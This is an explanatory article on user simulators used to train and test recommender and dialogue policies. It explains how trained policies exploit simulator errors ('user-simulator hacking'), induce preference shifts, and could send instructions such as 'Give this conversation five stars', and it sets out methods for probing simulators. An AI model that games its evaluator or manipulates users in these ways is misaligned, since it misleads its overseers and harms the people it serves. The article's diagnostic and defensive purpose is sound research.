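# Searching User Simulators for Implausible Responses That a Policy Could Exploit

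## User simulators and the claims about manipulation drawn from them

A user simulator, or user model, is a program that stands in for a person using an AI system. Given what the system shows or says, it returns a response, such as a click, a star rating, another ten minutes of viewing, or a typed reply. Engineers use these programs to train and test recommender systems, which pick the videos or articles a person sees next, and dialogue systems, such as telephone booking lines and chat assistants.

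Researchers who worry about manipulation also use user simulators to test whether an AI system learns to manipulate people. They train the system on simulated users, an experiment that would be hard to justify on the public. If the system raises its score by influencing those users in ways people would not endorse, the researchers treat this as evidence of manipulation. The strength of this evidence depends on how closely the simulated users resemble people, because a program can have weaknesses that no person has.

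### Policy, reward and the user as environment

The AI systems in these experiments mostly learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step, the system observes a situation (the state), takes an action and receives a number (the reward). The state then changes and the cycle repeats. The policy is the system's rule for choosing an action in each state, and training adjusts it to raise the total reward over the whole sequence, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. The designer decides what earns reward. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018), a survey of the field, gives typical choices: a booking system earns reward for completing the task in few turns, while a social chatbot earns it for engagement, measured by the number of turns in the conversation.

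The user determines what follows a policy's action, as the rules do in a board game. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) formalizes this for a recommender. The state *s* is the user together with their history on the system, the action *a* is the item recommended, and the reward *r(a, s)* is the user's feedback. A transition function *g(a, s)* gives the probabilities of the user's next state, and so describes the recommendation's effect on the person. If a program replaces the person, that program produces every reward the policy receives and every consequence of the policy's actions.

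Researchers replace real users with simulators for practical reasons. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005), Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues trained policies for a flight-booking line that had to collect only four facts from the caller. Even that small problem had 81 states and 256 possible actions, and each policy went through 100,000 training cycles, but they had only 697 real dialogues to work with. For recommenders, Ie, Hsu and colleagues point out in *RECSIM* (2019) that recordings also do not readily reveal how a user would have responded to something the old system never showed. Running a half-trained policy on real people costs money and may harm them.

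### Three kinds of user simulator

The oldest approach is to write rules for the user's behaviour. RecSim, the Google platform that Ie and colleagues describe, lets researchers assemble such users from parts. In one of its environments, a simulated viewer's interest in each topic is a number between −1 and 1, and the viewer's interest in a video depends on how well its topics match those interests. The viewer also has a time budget for the session. Each video reduces the budget by the video's length minus a bonus, which grows with the viewer's satisfaction and must be smaller than the length. Anyone can read these rules and dispute them. Ie and colleagues did not set out to build a "perfect" simulator, and they do not expect anyone to deploy policies trained in it.

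A simulator can instead get its behaviour from logs of what real users did. The simplest version is the bigram model, one of the three that Schatzmann and colleagues tested. It counts how often each user response followed each system action and samples its own replies at those frequencies. Current versions replace the counting with neural networks that take in a user's whole history. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a recommender policy on feedback from a learned model of this kind, which the paper describes as a useful proxy and "not an oracle for deterministic human behavior". Logs ground a simulator in real behaviour, but they provide much less evidence about how people would respond to things that earlier policies never showed them.

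Since about 2023, many researchers have asked a language model to play the user. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), this is the dominant kind of simulator for training AI assistants, and its most popular form requires no human data. Researchers tell the model that it is role-playing a human user, describe the user's goal, and ask it not to be too detailed. The results can be fluent but still very unlike people. In *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, Lin and Tomlin (2025) describe a language model playing a struggling algebra student that understood any explanation immediately and sometimes corrected the teacher.

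The alternative is to train the language model to produce the user's turns in recorded conversations. Naous and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, built UserLM-8b this way. Models of this type sound more like people, but they stray from the task or end the conversation before they have fully explained it. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, tried to fix this by adding reinforcement learning, with one reward for conveying the task and another for evading a detector of simulated text. They count a conversation as valid if it has no gross faults, ends properly, covers at least 80% of the task and gets past at least one of three such detectors. By this fairly forgiving standard, their model, UserLM-2.0, produces valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator.

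Many simulators mix the approaches. The film-booking simulator in *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (Li, Lipton and colleagues, 2016) uses rules to decide what the user means and a neural network to produce some of the wording. The use of language-model agents as simulated users is growing quickly in recommender research. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026) found them in 13.3% of the 2024 papers it reviewed and 24.7% of the 2025 papers.

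### Preference dynamics

A policy has little scope to manipulate a simulated user with fixed tastes, because it can do little more than learn what the user likes and supply it. It has more scope when the user's tastes or beliefs shift in response to what the system shows, which researchers call preference dynamics. An action then earns some immediate reward and also changes the user whose responses determine later rewards.

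Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, explain why optimising for long-term engagement creates an incentive to change users' preferences. Some tastes are easier to serve than others, perhaps because more content exists for them or because people who hold them strongly click more. A policy that maximises engagement over a long period therefore gains by moving users towards those tastes, and an ordinary engagement score doesn't penalise this. A system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still appear to perform well if the user stayed engaged. Optimising only for the next click doesn't reward planning such a shift, though it can still cause one by accident.

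A simulator in which users' preferences change needs a rule for how they change. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) says this rule can come from an existing model, taken from psychology or the study of how opinions spread, or from a model learned from data. Carroll and colleagues used both. For the "real" users in their experiment, they adapted a theory from economics in which people drift towards preferences that are more convenient to hold, given what they expect to be offered. They then trained a neural network on 7,500 recorded sequences of those users' choices and checked whether it could recover the drift. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), which uses a language model to simulate users, each user has a base profile drawn from a real person's history and a second profile that the language model periodically revises based on the user's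 recent choices. *PsyBer-Agent* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds fatigue and mood to shifting preferences and calibrates all three against interaction logs.

The rule for how users' preferences change is also the hardest part of a simulator to check. Logs record only choices, and Carroll and colleagues could infer preferences from them only by assuming in advance how a person with given preferences chooses. They tested their method on artificial users because nobody knows the true preferences of real ones. A claim that a policy shifted people's tastes therefore depends on the part of the simulator with the least direct evidence behind it.

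### Thirty hours a day

Suppose a team trains a video recommender to maximize minutes watched by simulated viewers who follow RecSim's budget rule. Each viewer has one session a day, with a 90-minute budget. At the start of training, the typical bonus is a quarter of a video's length, so an hour of video uses 45 minutes of budget and the viewer watches for two hours. By the end of training, the simulated viewers watch for an impossible 30 hours a day.

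If the bonus is a fixed fraction *f* of each video's length, a viewer with budget *B* watches for *B*/(1 − *f*) in total. The policy has found videos, or has cultivated tastes, for which *f* is 0.95. An hour of video then uses three minutes of budget, so a budget of 90 minutes lasts for 1,800 minutes, or 30 hours. The simulator required each bonus to be smaller than the video's length, but it had no rule limiting viewing to 24 hours a day.

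The 30-hour figure is obviously wrong, but the strategy behind it could still be harmful. The team has to decide which of three things it has found.

The policy's strategy may be a simulator exploit, meaning that it earns reward only because the simulator responds as no real person would. The simulator doesn't account for time of day, work or sleep. Real viewers shown the same sequence of videos would watch for their usual two hours and go to bed.

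Alternatively, the policy may have found a weakness that most people share, which the simulator exaggerates. For example, a feed that narrows onto one absorbing subject might make ordinary viewers lose track of time, so that they watch for three hours and regret the third. The team would then have a real manipulation finding, but the simulator's estimate of the effect would be far too high.

The remaining possibility is that only a few viewers have the weakness. Most would stop when they always did, while a small minority would watch through the night. Mean viewing time would not reveal this, because it rises from two hours to three whether everyone watches for an extra hour or one viewer in ten watches for an extra ten hours and the rest do not change. Those few are gameable users, people from whom a system can get positive feedback by harmful means, and they may be the very people the research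 ought to protect.

The same ambiguity arises with beliefs. Suppose a simulated user abandons a lifelong political conviction after one message from a chatbot. The language model simulating the user may have been trained to be agreeable. Alternatively, the message might persuade many real people, or only the few who would change such a conviction overnight.

A policy earns the same reward in simulation whether it has found a real human weakness or exploited an implausible simulator response, so the reward cannot show which it has done. A team that mistakes an exploit for a human weakness publishes a false alarm. But dismissing a manipulation finding as a simulator exploit because "nobody behaves like that" risks a false rejection, since some real people may respond that way.

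### The warning from dialogue research

Researchers building spoken booking systems found that policies could exploit user simulators long before language models existed. Schatzmann and colleagues fitted three user models of increasing sophistication to the same 697 dialogues, trained a policy on each, and scored the policies for quickly obtaining and confirming four facts from the caller. Researchers at the time usually tested a policy on the same user model that had trained it. By that test, all three policies did very well. Even the one trained on the crude bigram model scored 129.9, compared with 108.2 for the best of the four hand-built systems in the recordings. When the researchers tested the bigram policy on the most sophisticated user model, its score dropped to 62.9.

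The bigram policy often repeated a detail back to the caller without asking anything, then waited. The bigram user model tended to reply because it was built from counts of replies to turns that contained such a confirmation, so it could not learn that a confirmation on its own may get no answer. The better user model often stayed silent, as a person might, and the policy wasted many turns.

A second fault was harder to detect because swapping user models did not expose it. All the learned policies opened by asking for all four facts at once, whereas the hand-built systems asked for between 24% and 43% of the missing facts at a time. Real callers who are asked so many questions at once are likely to be misunderstood by the speech recogniser or to hang up. None of the three user models reflected this, and Schatzmann and colleagues concluded that the good scores were partly due to an "over-optimistic"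 level of cooperation. They also tested the policies without a simulator, by checking whether real dialogues that resembled a learned policy had gone better than others. The correlations were weak, at 0.28 for the policy from the best user model and 0.16 (not statistically significant) for the bigram policy. This test could reveal little about the four-question opening, because no system in the recordings had used it.

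Li and colleagues repeated the warning in 2016, cautioning that a policy can learn the "errors or loopholes" of a simulator fitted to data and so appear better than it is. They thought hand-written rules were a safer basis for training. That is reasonable for booking a film, but the budget rule shows that hand-written rules don't guarantee safety. In 2018 Gao and colleagues described it as a common observation that policies overfitted to one simulator may do badly with another simulator or with people. They called the gap between simulators and people the major limitation of training policies on simulators.

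If a booking system has learned to exploit flaws in its user simulator, deployment exposes the problem because real callers hang up. A finding that a policy manipulates simulated users won't be tested this way, because nobody is going to deploy a manipulative policy to see whether it works. The simulator therefore has to be checked beforehand, and little research addresses that task by name. The usable methods come from people with other aims: dialogue and recommender researchers who wanted their systems to work with real customers, specialists in model-based reinforcement learning (where a system trains inside a learned model of its environment), and cognitive scientists who study how people choose.

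## Why a policy trained in simulation finds the errors of the user model

The flight-booking policies of Schatzmann and colleagues learned to take advantage of a simulated caller because training kept whatever scored well, though nobody designed them to do so. Training with almost any flawed user model will have much the same result, even if the policy has no deliberate strategy.

### Selection for error

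Let *V*(π) be the return, or total reward, that a policy π would earn from real people, and *S*(π) the return it earns from the simulator. The difference between them is the model error, *E*(π), so that

*S*(π) = *V*(π) + *E*(π).

Training raises the simulated return *S* because that is the only return the simulator supplies. A policy can score highest because real people would respond well to it or because the simulator overestimates its return, and often for both reasons. The more the simulator's errors vary across policies, relative to how much the real returns vary, the more of the highest score is likely to be error.

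Training can exploit a simulator's errors even if they don't favor any direction overall. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when options are ranked by unbiased estimates of their value, the top one should be expected to be worse than its estimate. Suppose that a thousand policies would each keep real viewers watching for 60 minutes, and that a simulator's estimates for them have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The estimate for any policy chosen in advance is unbiased. But the best-scoring policy out of ten will look about 15 minutes better than it is, on average, and the best out of a thousand about 32 minutes better.

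Neighbouring policies share much of their error, so the problem is somewhat less severe than it would be with the same number of independent candidates. But reinforcement learning moves the policy in whichever direction raises the score, rather than sampling blindly, and user models often have errors that consistently favour certain behaviour. If a language model playing the user agrees too readily, each step towards seeking agreement raises the score, and training can push the policy a long way in that direction.

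Roboticists have the same problem with simulated physics. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) calls it simulation optimization bias. The paper considers a robot controller trained on *n* simulators that differ in mass, friction and other properties. In expectation, the best average score on those *n* simulators is at least as high as the best average score achievable over the whole range of simulators, and the gap cannot grow as *n* increases. Training on more simulators therefore helps, provided that the real robot falls within the range. That condition is much harder to meet when simulating people. For example, if the user model only produces viewers who don't need sleep, adding more of them won't correct the error.

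Selection also hides cases where the simulator underrates a harmful tactic that would work on real people, because training drops the tactic and nobody learns that it was dangerous. Simulator errors can therefore hide real manipulation as well as produce false signs of it, so finding no manipulation in simulation is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

### A straight line beyond its data

Suppose *x* measures how intensively a video service pushes recommendations, where *x* = 1 is the highest level it has used. A typical viewer watches for 60*x* − 20*x*² minutes a day, or zero once that expression turns negative. Viewing peaks at 45 minutes when *x* is 1.5, and by *x* = 3 the viewer has left the service. The logs evenly cover values of *x* from 0 to 1.

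An engineer fits a straight line to these logs by least squares. Over that range, the best linear approximation of *x*² is *x* − 1/6, so the fitted user model is 60*x* − 20(*x* − 1/6), or about 40*x* + 3.3. The model looks excellent across the logged range, where it accounts for 98% of the variation in viewing time and is never off by more than about 3.3 minutes.

| Intensity *x* | Real minutes | Predicted minutes | Error |
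|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 23.3 | −1.7 |
| 1 | 40 | 43.3 | +3.3 |
| 1.5 | 45 | 63.3 | +18.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 123.3 | +123.3 |
| 40 | 0 | 1,603.3 | +1,603.3 |

When a policy chooses *x*, training pushes *x* to whatever ceiling the designer has set, because the line rises by 40 minutes per unit everywhere. With a ceiling of 40, the user model predicts about 1,603 minutes of viewing, more than the 1,440 in a day, for a user who has actually left.

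More logs of the same kind would not help, because another million viewers between 0 and 1 would produce the same line. The engineer needs records of people at *x* = 2 or *x* = 3, which means running the experiment the simulator was supposed to replace. Engineers can instead penalise a policy for leaving the range of the data, but this limits what they can learn from the policy as well as the damage.

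The general name for this failure is extrapolation error, a model's error on inputs unlike its training data. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) describes how it arises in reinforcement learning. A system learning from a fixed set of records estimates an action's value partly from the value of the action its policy would take next. If the records contain little or nothing like that next action, the estimate is partly a guess, and the learning rule passes any error in it back to the estimates for earlier steps.

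Neural networks can fit the curve far better than a straight line inside the range of the data, but outside it many of them behave like the line. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Just beyond the training range, the predictions became almost perfectly linear along any direction away from the origin, and straight lines fitted to them accounted for over 99% of their variation. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, the kind in the viewing example.

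Smoother units do not prevent this. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) measured a network of GELU units, a common smooth alternative, and found that its error grew without limit on both sides, even though a single GELU unit flattens out on one side.

A better fit to the logs can even make the error harder to notice. The viewing curve has a slope of 20 at *x* = 1, so a network that matched the logs perfectly and then extrapolated at that slope would predict 820 minutes at *x* = 40. Somebody might just believe that figure, which is under 14 hours, even though the real viewer has left.

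These results concern fairly simple networks fitting numerical functions. They establish only that a language model's good behaviour when playing a user in ordinary conversations is poor evidence of how it will behave in strange ones, and they don't establish how it will go wrong there.

### How small errors add up

Even a user model that is nearly right everywhere can give a very inaccurate estimate of a policy's value over a long session. The simulation lemma, the standard result on this problem, bounds the difference between a policy's value in a model and its value in reality.

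Measure the model's error at each step by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the model and reality assign to any event. Suppose this never exceeds ε. Rewards run from 0 to *R* and the model gets them right, and each later step counts for γ times the one before. The most that anyone can earn is then *R*/(1 − γ). At each step, up to ε of the probability goes to the wrong next state, at a cost of at most γε*R*/(1 − γ). Adding up that cost over all the steps, with discounting, divides it by 1 − γ again. The two values therefore differ by at most

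γε*R*/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and *R* = 1, the bound is 99, and the largest possible value is 100. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing, even for a user model that is within one percentage point of reality at every step.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the classical bound is too pessimistic. The usual proof adds another 1% of misplaced probability at every step, so the total soon exceeds 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the model's predictions and reality. This overlap keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of its size at each step, which gives a bound of *R*/(1 − γ) − *R*/(1 − γ(1 − ε)), or about 50 with the same numbers.

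No general bound can be lower, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. In a version of their case with video viewers, each video earns a reward of 1. A real viewer has a 1% chance of leaving for good after each video, while the simulated viewer never leaves. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted reward is 100 for the simulated viewer and about 50 for the real one, so an error of one percentage point in the chance of leaving doubles the estimate.

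The lemma also requires the error to stay below ε in every state the policy can reach, which logs cannot establish. A test on logs measures only the average error over the states that real people reached under earlier policies. In the straight-line example, the user model passes any such test but fails completely at *x* = 3.

### Distribution shift in conversation

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derive a version of the lemma for conversations with a fixed number of turns. If the simulated user's reply distribution is off by δ at each of *H* turns, the simulated and real returns differ by at most *R*δ*H*(*H* + 1)/2. Here δ is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation distance. Early errors matter most because they change everything said afterwards. Going from 10 turns to 20 raises the multiplier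 on *R*δ from 55 to 210. The actual gap may be much smaller than this bound. But δ is the error in conversations between real people and the policy under test, and no such conversations exist if the policy has only talked to a simulator.

Training on recorded conversations instead of a simulator causes a related problem, because the policy practises replying to histories that another system produced. Wang and colleagues give the example of a maths tutor that makes a mistake in its first turn. A real student becomes confused or objects, but the tutor has never practised recovering from its own mistakes. The bound on the resulting error also grows with the square of the number of turns.

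Wang and colleagues used two user simulators to train a small language model, Gemma-3-4B, to edit documents with a user and to tutor a student in maths. One simulator was a language model with only a prompt telling it to play the user, and they had calibrated the other on example conversations. Before training, Gemma's edited documents scored 32.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a target text. Training against the prompted simulator cut this to 26.1, while training against the calibrated one raised it to 34.6. In tutoring, however, even the prompted simulator helped, raising accuracy from 82.3% to 89.3%, compared with 91.5% for the calibrated one.

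Wang and colleagues blame simulated users that accept bad work or give away the answer. Giving away the answer seems the likelier explanation for the editing result, because the reward came from comparing the final document with the target, and a simulated user's approval earned nothing by itself. The "human" conversations used for calibration came from a larger language model playing the user. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of simulator matters a great deal, but not that the calibrated simulator behaves like a real person.

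*LOGIGEN* (2026), which trains agents for tasks such as handling shop orders and airline bookings, reports a plainer case of reward rising as performance falls. It trained one agent with a simulated user whose replies varied and another with a user whose replies were nearly deterministic. The second agent earned more reward in training, and earned it sooner, but its performance on a separate benchmark got worse. *LOGIGEN* calls this user-simulator hacking. Its explanation is that an agent can learn phrasings that draw extra hints or favourable replies from a predictable user. The reward again depended on the finished task, here on whether a database ended up in the right state, so an objective final score doesn't stop a policy from exploiting the simulated user along the way.

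### Why predictive accuracy is weak protection

Developers often check a user model by giving it part of a real person's history and asking it to predict the next response. Suppose a viewer watches 20 videos and then leaves. A model that always predicts "watches another" is right 19 times out of 20, but when it is used as a simulator, the simulated viewer never leaves.

Testing a user model on prediction differs from testing it in simulation because each prediction starts from a real history. If the model makes an error at one step, the person's actual response replaces it before the next step. In a simulation, the model's own responses become the history, so its errors remain there uncorrected.

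*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the point with a standard learning task from psychology. A participant repeatedly chooses between two options, one of which pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%. After 50 trials the odds swap, and people switch their choice within several trials. A model that tends to repeat the last choice predicts most of this behaviour well and mainly misses the switch. When the model generates the choices itself, it does not reproduce the switch.

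They then tested Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained on human choices from 160 experiments. Centaur predicted choices in the switching task better than the general-purpose model it came from, but its own behaviour adapted less after the swap, and in some runs it never adapted. The reference choices in that comparison came from a simple learning model rather than from people. A second task used human data. People explore unfamiliar options more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a specialised model did, but the sequences it generated didn't show this effect. Centaur had trained on both kinds of task, so unfamiliarity can't explain the failures.

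Model-based reinforcement learning has a similar problem. Engineers train a model to predict well and then use it to earn reward, hoping that better predictions will lead to more reward. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named this problem objective mismatch and tested it with 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. Models that predicted recordings of expert control more accurately tended to earn more reward. When accuracy was measured on data from across the full range of situations, it had no clear relationship with reward.

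They also searched for a model that predicted well and controlled badly. Starting from a model that earned a reward of 176 on the pole task, they adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. The reward fell to 98, while the model's predictive score improved slightly. A small change to a good model can therefore produce one that predicts well but controls badly, though the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training does so. Three years later, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveyed several families of remedies.

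As an early remedy, Lambert and colleagues made the model most accurate along the path that a good policy would take. This helped when data were scarce, but they had to know the best path in advance. When the finding is that a policy manipulates somebody, the relevant path is the one along which it does so, and ordinary logs may contain nothing like it.

Newer work on language-model users has begun to use different criteria for training and judging simulators. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) rewards a simulator when a language-model judge cannot tell its response from the real user's. This produced more human-like responses than training the simulator to assign high probability to what people had said. But the simulator may learn to exploit the judge's blind spots, as the paper acknowledges, which is the same problem as a policy learning to exploit the simulator's errors.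 *MIMESIS* (2026) proposes judging simulators both on their fidelity to people and on how well policies trained on them work elsewhere. The second criterion is more relevant here because it tests the simulator in situations that a policy has steered it into.

### Small errors in models of people

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how accurate a model of a person has to be for a related problem, in which a system infers what someone wants from their choices. The inference depends on an assumed rule linking wants to choices.

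The first result applies when actions vary continuously. For any set of recorded choices and any margin of error, however small, there could be a person who stays within that margin of the assumed rule everywhere, yet whose inferred wants have a squared error above half its largest possible value. The proof constructs this person by changing their behaviour at exactly the recorded actions.

Hong and colleagues consider such a person contrived, and their second result is reassuring. It assumes log-concavity, which roughly means that making a favoured option more rewarding never makes a person stop favouring it. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the inferred goal is at most a constant times the average error in the model of behaviour. They also collected demonstrations from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The inferred goal became steadily more accurate as the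 model of behaviour moved closer to how these people played.

That optimism applies only partly to simulated users. Hong and colleagues average the model's error over situations that the person actually reached, and nothing in their set-up searches for the situations where the model is worst. A policy in training does, in effect, search for those situations, because they can yield the highest reward. Hong and colleagues' result also matters for claims that a recommender has shifted people's tastes, such as those of Carroll and colleagues, because these claims rest on an assumed rule of the same kind. If a policy drives simulated users into situations where that rule fails, the inferred change in taste may be wrong even when the recorded clicks are accurate.

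## How to search a user model for responses no person would give

Training steers a policy towards a user model's errors because those errors earn reward. Before anyone relies on a policy's results in simulation, a researcher can deliberately search for the same errors by looking for inputs that make the user model respond implausibly. There is no standard procedure for this, but one is easy to assemble from methods in software testing, where engineers feed a program strange inputs until it crashes and then cut each crashing input down to the part that caused the crash.

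### The steps of a probe

The team begins by choosing a response to push. It should be one that the suspect policy's reward depends on, such as minutes watched per day, a star rating, or movement on a ten-point belief scale. An input *x* consists of the simulated user's starting profile and everything the policy then shows or says. Most simulators respond partly at random, so the team runs each input several times and takes the average response, *y*(*x*). It also needs a human yardstick, *h*(*x*), the largest response it would accept from a real person in that situation. This might be the 99th percentile among people whom researchers have observed. The score for an input is the excess,

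*e*(*x*) = *y*(*x*) − *h*(*x*),

and the probe looks for allowed inputs that make the excess as large as possible.

A search for the largest raw response would mostly return strong but ordinary cases. For example, it might find that simulated fans of a series watch four episodes in a row when a new season comes out, which real fans also do. Subtracting the human limit *h* removes them, but the result is only as good as the data behind *h*, and *h* is hard to set.

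Suppose a team probes a language model that plays a firm opponent of nuclear power, starting at 9 on a ten-point scale of opposition. The search finds a 300-word message after which the simulated user reports a 2. Based on experiments with real people, the team treats any shift of more than 3 points after one message as implausible. This shift is 7 points, which exceeds the limit by 4. The team stores the message, the profile and the random seed so that anyone can reproduce the result.

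The team then shortens the message by deleting one sentence at a time and putting back any sentence whose removal makes the effect disappear. Only one sentence remains: "As you said earlier, you no longer oppose this." The language model treats this as part of its script, whereas a person would deny having said it. Because the full message looked like a persuasive argument, a reader could easily have mistaken the result for real manipulation.

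Replaying a hit helps rule out chance. Suppose the simulator gives an implausible answer once in 1,000 runs, whatever the input. If the team tries 10,000 inputs once each, it will get about ten hits by chance. Each has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of recurring in two or more of 20 fresh runs, so a short replay removes nearly all of them. The team should also replay the triggering sentence with other topics and user profiles to see how general the fault is.

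A hit counts against a manipulation finding only if the policy behind that finding relied on it, so the team has to search the policy's own conversations for the sentence or close variants of it.

### Inputs a real policy could produce

Almost any simulator will break if the researcher can feed it anything. In RecSim, for example, a researcher could set a viewer's satisfaction to a value at which each video uses up almost no time, but this would only show that the formula has extreme values. A policy can change satisfaction only through the videos it picks. The probe should therefore start from an ordinary simulated user and take only actions available to the policy, for no more steps than a session allows. If no sequence of videos in the catalogue raises the bonus to 95% of a video's length, the 30-hour viewing day cannot arise in training.

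The search should be limited only by what the policy is able to do, however odd. Narrowing it further, to inputs that resemble what existing systems do, would exclude many of the exploits that matter. For example, the bigram policy of Schatzmann and colleagues kept repeating a detail to the caller without asking anything, which no designer would have listed as normal behaviour.

A chatbot can send any text, including instructions addressed to the simulated user, while a recommender that ranks existing videos can only choose among them. For example, a chatbot could write "Give this conversation five stars." A language model trained to follow instructions may well obey, where a customer would ignore the message or be annoyed. Absurd instructions are therefore a fair test of a simulated chat user, but not of a simulated film viewer, because the recommender could not send them.

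### Four ways to search

| Search method | Access needed | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed extreme tests | Ability to run the simulator | Researchers' time | Anything nobody thought of |
| Gradient search | The model's internals | Low per step | Exploits behind hard rules or in natural text |
| Reinforcement learning | Ability to run the simulator | Many thousands of sessions | Triggers that pay nothing until complete |
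| Search by a language model | Ability to run the simulator | Moderate number of model calls | Odd inputs that don't resemble persuasion |

Hand-designed tests are the natural place to start. The tester lists things people cannot do, such as going without sleep or memorising a long list at a glance, and writes inputs that could lead the simulator to do them. These tests can expose a missing limit in an afternoon, but they won't expose a fault that depends on an unlikely combination of profile, timing and content.

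In gradient search, the team computes how the excess would change with a small change in each part of the input, moves the input in the direction that raises the excess, and pulls it back whenever it leaves the allowed range. On the straight-line model of viewing time, the search reaches the ceiling in a few large steps. The method works less well on simulators with hard rules, because a rule such as "leave when the budget reaches zero" gives little or no slope to follow. Text is also difficult, because a word cannot change by a small amount. Versions of the method for text use the gradient to suggest which word to swap and then test the swap, and they often produce gibberish. A policy might send gibberish too, but only if nothing in its training favours fluent language.

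The team can also train a second policy whose reward is the excess. This needs no access to the simulator's internals, and it can discover strategies that take many steps, such as building up a preference and then exploiting it. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan trained adversaries this way against models of human choice. Reinforcement learning is probably the best choice for a team that can use only one automated method, because it most closely resembles the process that creates simulator exploits. It takes a lot of compute when a large language model has to write each simulated reply. It also struggles to find exploits that work like a password, because a nearly correct attempt earns no more reward than a wrong one.

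In the remaining method, a language model proposes the inputs. The team shows it earlier attempts with their scores, asks for new ones likely to score higher, tests them and repeats. A few hundred attempts may be enough to find something, and the results are readable. But a language model tends to suggest tactics it has read about, such as flattery, false deadlines and appeals to authority. These tactics work on people too, so hits that use them are the hardest to classify as exploits. The model is much less likely to propose something like confirming a flight date and then saying nothing.

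### What an empty search is worth

A recommender that chooses 20 videos in order from a catalogue of 1,000 can produce 10⁶⁰ different sessions. If a team tries a million random sessions and finds no implausible response, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million such sessions contain one. But a policy in training doesn't sample at random, so it can find and exploit a fault that affects only one session in a billion if a path of rising reward leads there.

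An automated search that follows rising reward is more informative than random sampling, but it can still miss serious faults in the user model. It may stop too early, settle on a minor fault, or use a plausibility test so lenient that it accepts a response no person would give. If the policy trained for 100,000 sessions and the search ran for 500, finding nothing is only weak evidence that the policy had nothing to exploit.

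A team can test its search by planting faults in a copy of the simulator and checking how many the search finds. One planted fault might be a simulated viewer who never leaves after three cooking videos followed by a news item. If the search misses most of the planted faults, its failure to find natural ones is weak evidence that the simulator has none. Finding every planted fault shows that the search can detect faults like those, but natural faults may be stranger.

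### Average realism

Most checks on user simulators compare their typical behaviour with that of people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this on an unusually large scale in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent serves airline and retail customers and a language model normally plays the customer. They recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators on the same tasks, using the same agent throughout.

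The simulated customers were wordier, more polite and more forthcoming than the human ones. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its turns were short and 49.0% were polite, compared with 29.0% and 15.3% of human turns. People sometimes told the agent that its refusal was ridiculous, whereas simulators more often changed their approach (19.1% of turns for GPT-4o and 8.4% for people). The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulated ratings were also too generous, with GPT-5.1 overestimating the overall quality of an interaction by 18% of the rating scale.

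Zhou and colleagues score the overlap between each pair of behavioural figures by dividing twice the smaller figure by the sum of the two and multiplying by 100. GPT-4o scores about 48 for politeness and 7 for short turns. The overall index averages four groups of these scores with two measures of agreement, one on how often the agent succeeds and one on how people rate it. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

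These comparisons show that the simulators are too easy on the agent, which matters to anyone measuring whether an agent works. They cannot show whether a simulator has an exploitable response. Suppose one ordinary turn in 10,000 contains a phrase that makes a simulated customer accept anything. In 165 conversations of ten turns each, the phrase has only about a 15% chance of appearing. If it appears once, it changes the customer's average behaviour by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But a trained policy can use the phrase in every conversation. Conversely, a simulator could be far too polite on average and still refuse every unreasonable offer.

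Improving the averages is also difficult. When the researchers prompted GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people they had observed, some features moved towards the human figures, but its index on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The agent succeeded less often with four simulators that other researchers had trained for user simulation or human-like behaviour than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty in following complicated roles rather than to realism.

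Tests of average behavior are still useful for deciding what to probe. If they show that simulated customers tend to try a different approach when people would complain, a sensible early test is to have the agent repeatedly refuse something the customer is entitled to. Researchers studying manipulation would want to know if the simulated customer gives in.

### Simulated users who forget what they want

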